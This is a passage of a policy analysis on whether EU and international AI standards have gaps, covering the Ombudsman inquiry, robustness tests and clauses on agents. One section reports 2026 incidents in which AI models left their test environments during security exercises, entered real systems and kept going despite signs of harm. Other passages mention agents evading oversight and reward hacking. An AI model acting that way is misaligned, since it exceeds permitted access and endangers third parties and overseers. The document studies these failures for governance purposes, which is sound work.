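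The criteria also conflict. A committee risks interpreting the law if it sets a level of acceptable discrimination, but gives providers room for arbitrary choices if it doesn't. A strict procedure might avoid both problems, but much of it would concern the company rather than the product.

The Commission also checks whether a standard guarantees the level of protection that the Act requires and meets the technical terms of the Commission's request. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over the standard's concept of risk, which shows that officials can find substantive faults.

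Officials could find that fault by comparing two definitions. It would be harder to judge a clause that let a recruitment tool's error rate for disabled applicants exceed the rate for others by ten percentage points. The Commission leaves technical content to the standards bodies, but the legal test in Article 9 is technical feasibility. Whether a ten-point gap satisfies the law therefore depends partly on whether good developers can already achieve a gap of three, and officials need to know that before they can decide the legal question.

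### Crushed stone, toys and the status of a standard

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder for the Commission to treat this work as a private matter. The earlier one concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked because the crushed stone under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016, the Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it.

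In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman also concludes from *James Elliott* that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that final drafts comply before it publishes their references. The judgment therefore gives much more support to a duty on the Commission to monitor the drafting than to a duty to let the public observe it.

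The Commission lists reforms it made after the ruling. It revised its template for requests, gave officials guidance on checking standards, and moved citations to the Official Journal series that contains legislation. It also lists its 2015 handbook on standardisation, which predates the ruling by a year.

The other case, *Public.Resource.Org*, began when two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the standards. In March 2024, the Court overturned the refusal, ruling that people must have free access to the law.

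The Commission holds that the judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argues that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

This argument misses a step because the Court was ruling on finished standards. It took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out. There might be an overriding public interest in those documents for another reason, such as the standards' effect on fundamental rights. The commercial argument is also stronger for nearly final drafts, which a company might use instead of buying the standard, than for meeting agendas, which are not sold.

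A better reason for secrecy is to protect frank discussion, but minutes that recorded decisions and reasons without naming speakers would largely do that too.

Public access also faces a practical obstacle, because the EU's law on access to documents applies to documents that an institution holds, and the standards bodies keep JTC 21's documents on their own platform. Five officials in the main AI Office unit can open the committee's folders with a personal login, but the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department responsible does not receive agendas and minutes directly. Officials can therefore follow the committee closely without the public gaining a right to see its records.

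### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Six months earlier, the European Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for "the way in which they produce it". The group argued that the Commission had to make the drafting open and balanced because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

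Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September and wrote that the Commission's disclaimer seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. She sent 13 questions about how the Commission reviews the work, how open the process is and who takes part. She also asked to inspect documents, including the results of any interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has responsibilities before, during and after the drafting. It complained that Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted its letter incompletely, leaving out the mention of its power to endorse a standard or not. It then described the letter as disclaiming responsibility for technical content. The letter had also disclaimed responsibility for the process, which is what the Court's words about detailed monitoring concern. The inquiry had therefore led the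 Commission to change its position somewhat even before the inquiry ended.

The Commission says it monitors openness partly through what the standards bodies report about themselves. They must send it an annual report on transparency and participation, and a report every six months on the AI request. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its members, the national standards bodies. A national body that seldom hears from disability organisations may misjudge how inclusive it is.

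By April 2026, Anjinho was satisfied with much of what the Commission had told her about its monitoring, but not with its answers on transparency. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had any legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. Anjinho also noted the Commission's work to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested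 how. The headline of the European Ombudsman's announcement two days later was about this request. The Commission is free to ignore this request, because an ombudsman cannot give orders to an EU institution.

The finding on substantive review deserves some weight because the Ombudsman's staff could inspect documents that outsiders cannot see. But an ombudsman judges whether an institution has done its job properly, and the Commission had so far carried out only one interim review and cited one standard, on quality management. Anjinho did not have to decide whether the Commission's officials would recognise a bad clause on discrimination.

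In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. More openness could help. If a working group published its reasons for choosing a measure of fairness, an equality lawyer could point out a mistake before the public enquiry, while the text is still easy to change.

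The Commission has some leverage to obtain this because it helps to fund the standards bodies and will have to extend its AI request if the work is to continue after February 2027. In return, it could ask for minutes without names, or for a count of experts by type of employer. CEN and CENELEC are free to turn down a request, so they might refuse. A duty in the standardisation law would be firmer, and the European Parliament and the member states could try to add one to the revision the Commission proposed in October 2026.

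### If a bad clause gets through

A disability organisation cannot lodge a formal objection to a cited standard, so it would have to persuade a member state or the European Parliament to do so. The Commission had not cited any AI Act standard before 14 October 2026, so nobody could have used this procedure to have one withdrawn before then. The Commission also rules on objections, so it would be reviewing its own decision to approve the text.

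Courts offer another remedy, since a national judge can ask the Court of Justice what an unclear clause means, as the Irish judges did. A ruling could help an applicant if a provider had exploited vague wording, but it would help less if the standard clearly let the provider rely on an average or never mentioned the hazard.

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows the Commission to write the rules itself by issuing "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It may do so if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fulfil the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirements, and none expected within a reasonable time.

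CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications for AI. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish and said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would reach companies sooner but would not give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission promised to reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

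Common specifications would be more open than a standard, because the Commission normally publishes drafts of them for comment and representatives of the member states vote on them. People could read them without paying and influence them without joining a national body. But the Commission's reluctance to write them is understandable. It would need to find people to do the work, and the dozen officials who reviewed JTC 21's drafts are far fewer than the committee's 200 or so experts. It would also have to decide openly how much discrimination is acceptable, which the committee has so far left to providers.

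The Commission could recruit independent experts, as it did for the code of practice, though they too left the acceptable level of risk to companies. The possibility of common specifications may be more useful as pressure on the committee, because a working group that knows the Commission can write its own text has a reason to keep a difficult clause on fundamental rights.

### Where no public authority reviews the text

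No government or international authority has to approve an ISO or IEC standard after the national bodies have voted for it, although some of those bodies have close ties to their governments. A participating country can appeal to higher levels of the two organisations if it thinks a committee has made a serious mistake. It can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that the decision harms trade or public interests such as safety, health or the environment. Those examples do not include fundamental rights, so an appeal over unfair treatment would be harder to make.

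Much of the checking happens after publication. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, when national bodies can ask for a revision. Five years is a long time for a standard on testing language models. Buyers and certification auditors may notice sooner that a standard misses a hazard, but an auditor's job is only to check whether a company meets the standard. If a government wants to write an ISO standard into its law, its officials must judge whether the standard protects people well enough. The Commission did this with ISO/IEC 42001, but a country with a small regulator may have nobody able to make that judgement.

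The national standards bodies' vote was also the last formal check on ETSI's security standard for AI.

At the IETF, the area directors and the steering group review texts instead of an outside body, and unlike the Commission, they can delay a text on technical grounds alone. Anyone who disagrees with a working group's decision can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. The person appealing can argue that the group ignored their views or made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the result.

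An individual researcher therefore has a stronger right of appeal at the IETF than at ISO or in the EU. But the people who hear the appeal are network specialists. They could readily judge a complaint that an agent protocol lets an attacker reuse an old permission. To judge a complaint that the protocol makes it too easy for a misbehaving agent to copy itself, they would need advice from someone who studies such agents, and the procedure does not require them to seek it.

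The IETF also relies on people who build software from its documents and report what does not work. Their reports are a good test of whether messages arrive, because users notice within minutes when they do not. But a recruitment agent that misleads applicants can use the same protocol for months before anybody complains, and the engineers who implemented the protocol may never hear about it.

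## Do the standards have gaps, and is missing expertise the cause?

To show that a standard has a gap, a critic has to name a risk, look for the clause that should cover it, and ask whether two competent assessors who applied that clause to the same system would reach the same verdict. The gap may be a missing clause, or a clause so vague that one assessor passes the system and the other fails it, which lets companies choose the reading that suits them.

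ETSI's rule on permissions does well on this test because two assessors who open the recruitment tool's email settings will see the same permissions. A clause that lets the firm set its own criteria for acceptable discrimination does badly, because the assessors may agree that the firm has criteria but disagree about whether rejected applicants have any protection. A standard need not cover every risk; one for seat belts need not mention tyres. But an omission is a fault when no other document covers the risk, or when users mistakenly believe that this one does.

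Researchers could run the test by giving the same files to several assessors. A common measure of agreement, called kappa, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 80 of 100 systems but would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. None of the four published analyses discussed here measured agreement this way using the clauses of a standard. They examined the law, the committees' plans or the known scope of the drafts instead, so their findings are less direct than those of a proper test.

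### What the law leaves to the drafters

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, measured how much the AI Act itself covers the ways AI fails. They split the articles on high-risk systems into individual obligations, mostly by looking for the word "shall", and removed permissions, introductory phrases and the Commission's duties. Four raters then sorted the remaining 87 obligations.

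| What the obligation mainly concerns | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data | 27 | 31% |
| A process the provider must run | 40 | 46% |
| A document the provider must produce | 20 | 23% |

All 18 obligations in Article 9, which covers risk management, are about process. The article requires providers to find the foreseeable risks but leaves them to work out how AI fails. Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 sources of risk from the other articles. These include mislabelled data, poisoned data and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The researchers found no explicit treatment of distribution shift, in which a system meets cases unlike its training data, or of emergent behaviour, which nobody designed.

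The raters agreed least about which obligations concern AI risks, with a kappa of 0.61 for the group and only 0.46 for one pair. All four worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and they had already refined their instructions on a sample of 21 obligations. A group that included equality lawyers might well have agreed less.

The study covers the Act, not a standard, so the missing risks are not yet gaps in the standards. Drafters have to cover these risks from their own knowledge, and the Act contains little guidance for them, particularly on risk management.

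The Commission's request is also limited to high-risk systems and does not cover general-purpose models, though many products combine the two. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that a firm building a recruitment tool on another company's model must obtain that company's documentation and include the model's known limits in its own risk assessment. The firm's duty extends to risks that the documentation leaves out, but none of the requested standards covers the model in which those risks arise. It would be unfair to blame JTC 21 for that omission, since it follows from the scope of the Commission's request.

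### One requirement, two different tests

The request covers robustness, which means roughly that a system keeps working when conditions change. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but doesn't explain how to measure it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) examined whether existing and planned standards supply the missing detail. They argue that an assessor must know which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

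By then, Europe had adopted one international document on the subject, a technical report on neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system can do that, so every assessor has to choose which circumstances to consider.

They compare two studies of software that detects disease in medical images. The kidney cancer researchers altered images of tissue using six methods of attack, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis researchers trained their model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how much worse the software became at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

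Suppose two assessors test the tuberculosis software for robustness. One tries the six attacks and passes it. The other tries it on American patients, finds that it misses many cases, and fails it. Both tested it competently, and a clause that only requires robustness gives no reason to prefer either verdict.

The Commission foresaw this problem, and its request asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. Its Joint Research Centre, however, prefers a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible, and conclude that the planned standards do not appear sufficient to meet the request. Their conclusion is a forecast, because they assessed the work programme rather than draft texts. A planned ISO/IEC document on attacks and distribution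 shift may prove them wrong, at least for neural networks.

A committee cannot solve the problem just by setting one numerical limit for all uses. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. It recommends that general standards define the tests and that separate documents set the limits for each sector.

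They also propose that when a model gives different outputs for the same input, assessors should check whether its measured properties stay stable. If the hospital triage model misses between 2% and 3% of urgent cases across 20 repeated runs, an assessor can rely on the result. If the rate varies between 1% and 9%, two assessors who each run the test once could reach opposite verdicts. A general standard could require providers to report this variation without setting a limit on missed cases.

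Bisconti and Galisai make an argument about how standards should work but do not examine any draft clause by clause. Bisconti also co-wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law*, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

### Agents that change after the assessment

*AI Agents Under EU Law* has nine authors, including Adam Leon Smith and James Gealy, who have both edited AI standards. Some of the authors therefore have firsthand knowledge of the drafting, but confidentiality meant they could cite clauses only from the quality management draft, in the version that the national bodies rejected in January 2026. For the other drafts, they worked out from the Act's requirements what a standard would have to address, which may differ from what the drafts do address.

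They identify three things agents may do that the European drafts do not cover: pass tasks to other agents, carry memories from one session to the next, and connect to tools the provider did not know about when it assessed the agent. Suppose a provider assesses a recruitment agent that uses a calendar and an email account. If the agent later discovers a background-checking service and starts rejecting applicants because of its reports, the assessment no longer describes the agent the employer is using.

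Providers cannot test every possibility in advance. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* different paths. With ten tools and six steps, there are up to a million paths, and a tester who tried one a minute without stopping would need almost two years to try them all.

The paper also compares the drafts with a security survey by Kim and colleagues, which sorts threats from agents into five categories. According to the paper, the drafts substantively address two of these, injected instructions and excessive permissions, but leave out attacks that spread between agents, attacks through the interfaces agents use, and problems caused by the agents' own autonomy.

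SC 42's documents have similar limits. ISO/IEC 42005 has no method for identifying the people an agent's helpers affect. ISO/IEC 42105, draft guidance on human oversight, assumes that a person reviews separate outputs from one system. ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, addresses injected instructions and the misuse of permissions through chains of tools, but it is guidance and has no testable requirements.

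The European drafts contain some of what critics want. According to the paper, the cybersecurity draft gives the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them. The trustworthiness draft has provisions on agents that evade human oversight, which a model may learn to do if its training rewards it. Evading oversight is a central concern of AI safety researchers.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

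These analyses look for what is missing from a text. An analysis could also start from a failure and look for the clause that should have made somebody foresee it.

In 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, got out of their test environments during security exercises and entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed its case first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, examines four cases involving the company's own models. The models were supposed to attack practice targets. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

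Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and continued their task even when this could cause harm. Its July report had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both the models' behaviour and weak operational security. The company was assessing its own products, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. But this change also shows how hard it is for even one competent assessor to reach a stable verdict.

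A useful clause would have required someone to check whether the model could reach anything outside the test (isolation), or to ask what it would do with such access (conduct).

| Document | Nearest provision | Isolation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Separate environments for development and tuning | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Advice on identifying sources of risk | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
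| ISO/IEC 42001 | A risk process and an impact assessment | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| European drafts | Limits on what an agent can do, and provisions on evading oversight | Covered in principle, for high-risk systems | Partly covered, for high-risk systems |

The nearest clause in EN 304 223 is Provision 5.2.2-3, which requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, "backed by technical controls to ensure separation and principle of least privilege". One assessor could treat a test before release as part of development and find that the open connection broke this rule. Another could answer that testing has its own clause, and that the provision's stated reason for separation is to keep non-public training data inside. Both readings are reasonable, so the clause fails the two-assessor test in this case.

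Other provisions are relevant but don't clearly cover this case. Developers who work with an external provider must carry out a due diligence assessment, and an outside partner had built Anthropic's tests, but the standard includes no instruction to check the partner's network. The rule on permissions applies where an AI system "will be interacting with other systems", but nobody planned for these models to interact with real systems. The testing clause concerns the security of the model, whereas these exercises measured how well the model could attack something else.

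None of these provisions would clearly have led a developer to ask about the model's conduct. ETSI also did not design the standard for academics who test systems only for research. One of the models was an internal research model. Its developer is a company, not an academic, but assessors could disagree about whether the standard suits a model that the company never intends to release.

ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 leave it to the company to discover such a risk. ISO/IEC 23894 lists a high degree of automation among the sources of risk, but only as advice. ISO/IEC 42001 would require a company to assess the risk and decide what to do about it if the company had already thought of it, but a company could also follow its process conscientiously, fail to find the risk and keep its certificate.

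The most useful idea comes from the European work on cybersecurity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The limit has to be in the software around the model. Anyone applying that principle to Anthropic's tests would have checked the network rather than relying on a sentence in the instructions. But the European standard will apply to high-risk systems, and the ability to attack computers does not by itself put a general-purpose model in pre-release testing in that category.

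The voluntary code of practice comes closer, since companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission has also looked into such models without waiting for a standard. By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

More expertise on the committees would probably have produced a better clause on isolation, because security engineers routinely separate test networks. It is less likely to have produced a better clause on conduct. Anthropic employs many AI safety researchers, yet its testing before release did not reveal the behaviour. The tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The company says that designing tests that reliably predict a model's behaviour in use is an open research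 problem.

### Which cause fits the gaps?

That difference between isolation and conduct suggests that the gaps do not all have the same cause. There are at least four other possible explanations besides missing expertise, and each should produce a different pattern of gaps.

| Possible cause | Pattern of gaps it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Mistakes and omissions that a specialist would notice quickly, in subjects the drafters do not know |
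| Narrow mandate | Whole subjects missing, but good coverage of everything inside the boundary |
| Need for consensus | Vague wording where members' interests conflict, and requirements that weaken from draft to draft |
| Lack of time | Slips, unfinished parts and neglect of recent problems, which later editions repair |
| Immature science | No firm requirement where researchers lack a reliable method, whoever writes the text |

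If missing expertise is the main cause of the gaps, clauses on security should be precise where security specialists write them, and clauses on rights should be vague where committees have few rights specialists. At first sight, the drafts fit this pattern. The European cybersecurity draft distinguishes an agent's permission to read email from its permission to send it, while the risk management draft lets providers choose their own criteria for acceptable harm to rights.

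The comparison is not quite fair, because the two groups started with different material. Schnitzer and colleagues trace five kinds of attack and weakness, including poisoned data and manipulated inputs, to a single paragraph of Article 15. Article 9 contains nothing so specific. Part of the security drafters' precision therefore comes from the list in the law.

The standards on datasets and bias were among the most delayed, even though Article 10, on data, contains 11 of the 27 obligations about AI-specific risks, more than any other article. This suggests that detailed law isn't enough to make a standard easy to write, and the delay fits the Commission's complaint about a shortage of technical expertise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that significant parts of the draft were still under development in early 2026, especially on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

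This is some of the better evidence for missing expertise, but delay is an unreliable sign that drafters lack knowledge. The cybersecurity draft also needed extensive rewriting after the Commission criticised it, even though security is the field in which standards committees have the most experience.

EN 304 223 allows a cleaner comparison, because one ministry and one committee produced the whole text under the same procedure. Seventeen of its 19 provisions on assets, infrastructure and the supply chain contain a requirement, compared with four of the 15 on testing, human responsibility and monitoring. The drafters mostly set requirements for the parts of an AI system that resemble ordinary software, and mostly gave advice about its behaviour.

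Both groups of provisions had the same deadline and approval procedure, so neither can easily explain that difference. The drafters may have known less about behaviour, or had no accepted method to prescribe. DSIT weakened the testing clause partly because no international framework existed, which points to the lack of a method. Counting requirements also measures how binding a text is, not how precise it is. A firm duty to have "processes and tools" for tracking assets still leaves assessors much room to disagree about what satisfies it.

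**A narrow mandate** explains the largest omissions, where whole subjects are missing. The European request leaves out general-purpose models, and DSIT and ETSI confined their text to cybersecurity. DSIT left safety out knowingly, so ignorance is a poor explanation for that omission. But a narrow mandate cannot explain vagueness on the subjects it covers. The European request covers robustness and calls for technical options, yet Tamponi and colleagues still expected the resulting texts to be general.

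Gaps also arise between committees' mandates. A company that sells an AI agent in Europe may need the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act as well as those for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, different committees write these standards, with no formal way to coordinate them and no published comparison of their requirements. Even if each committee is competent in its own field, the company could miss a risk that none of the standards cover.

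If **the need for consensus** explains the gaps, texts should get weaker as more people have to accept them. DSIT's draft lost its requirement to show that models perform as intended, and JTC 21's risk group moved its catalogue of hazards out of the standard. Both changes fit this explanation but don't prove that compromise was the cause, since DSIT also had a technical reason and the risk group was short of time. The code of practice also let companies decide how much risk is acceptable, although its drafters needed no votes from national bodies, so committee voting cannot be the only reason thresholds are missing.

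**Lack of time** explains other faults. The definitions in EN 304 223 contain slips that another careful reading would have caught. The newest surveys of attacks on agents appeared after the European drafters had done most of their work on cybersecurity, so the January 2026 draft did not reflect them. A second edition can fix both. Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for the missing thresholds. JTC 21's risk management draft reached its public enquiry more than a year after the original deadline and still left the criteria to providers. ISO and IEC, which had no AI Act deadline, left similar choices to companies in ISO/IEC 42001.

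**Immature science** is the explanation that best fits the clauses on agents. An ETSI group that writes standards for the Cyber Resilience Act agreed to leave browsers with built-in AI agents out of its browser standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that there was "simply not enough experience" with a new and rapidly changing technology. This evidence is unusually direct because it includes both a decision to exclude something and the reason. But a group without AI specialists might give the same reason, so it does not entirely rule out missing expertise.

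The science is more mature in some areas than in others, and where a method already exists, the state of research does not explain why a standard omits it. Bisconti and Galisai stress how poor current evaluation methods are, but they still list measures that a standard could require now. These include testing by people independent of the developers, gradual release, and analysis of known failures such as tool misuse and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies its scoring system without doing what its designers wanted. The kidney cancer and tuberculosis researchers also had working methods, though they needed different ones.

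Missing expertise is the most plausible explanation for omissions of this kind. To offer providers a real choice of robustness tests, a committee would need someone who knows how pathologists prepare tissue, someone who knows how X-rays differ between hospitals, and similar specialists in recruitment, policing and credit. No general committee on AI can have all of them, so the decision to write a single standard for all sectors causes much of the shortage. Bisconti and Galisai's separate documents for each sector would make the task manageable, because each group would need only specialists in its own sector.

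The IETF's work on AI preferences is a second case. The group's first categories failed at the last call, apparently because too few search engine experts had studied them. The mandate had not changed and the science was not new, so missing expertise is the most likely cause. Outsiders can judge this because the IETF publishes its drafts, minutes and mailing lists.

Nobody outside JTC 21 can do the same for a clause on discrimination. The comments on each draft and the editors' replies would show whether members had rejected a stricter proposal as outside the request, failed to agree on it, run out of time or concluded that no sound method existed. If the drafters lacked the expertise, the comments would probably contain no stricter proposal, because nobody in the group would have thought of one. Researchers could check whether such proposals are missing if the greater transparency that the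 European Ombudsman has requested extended to these comments.
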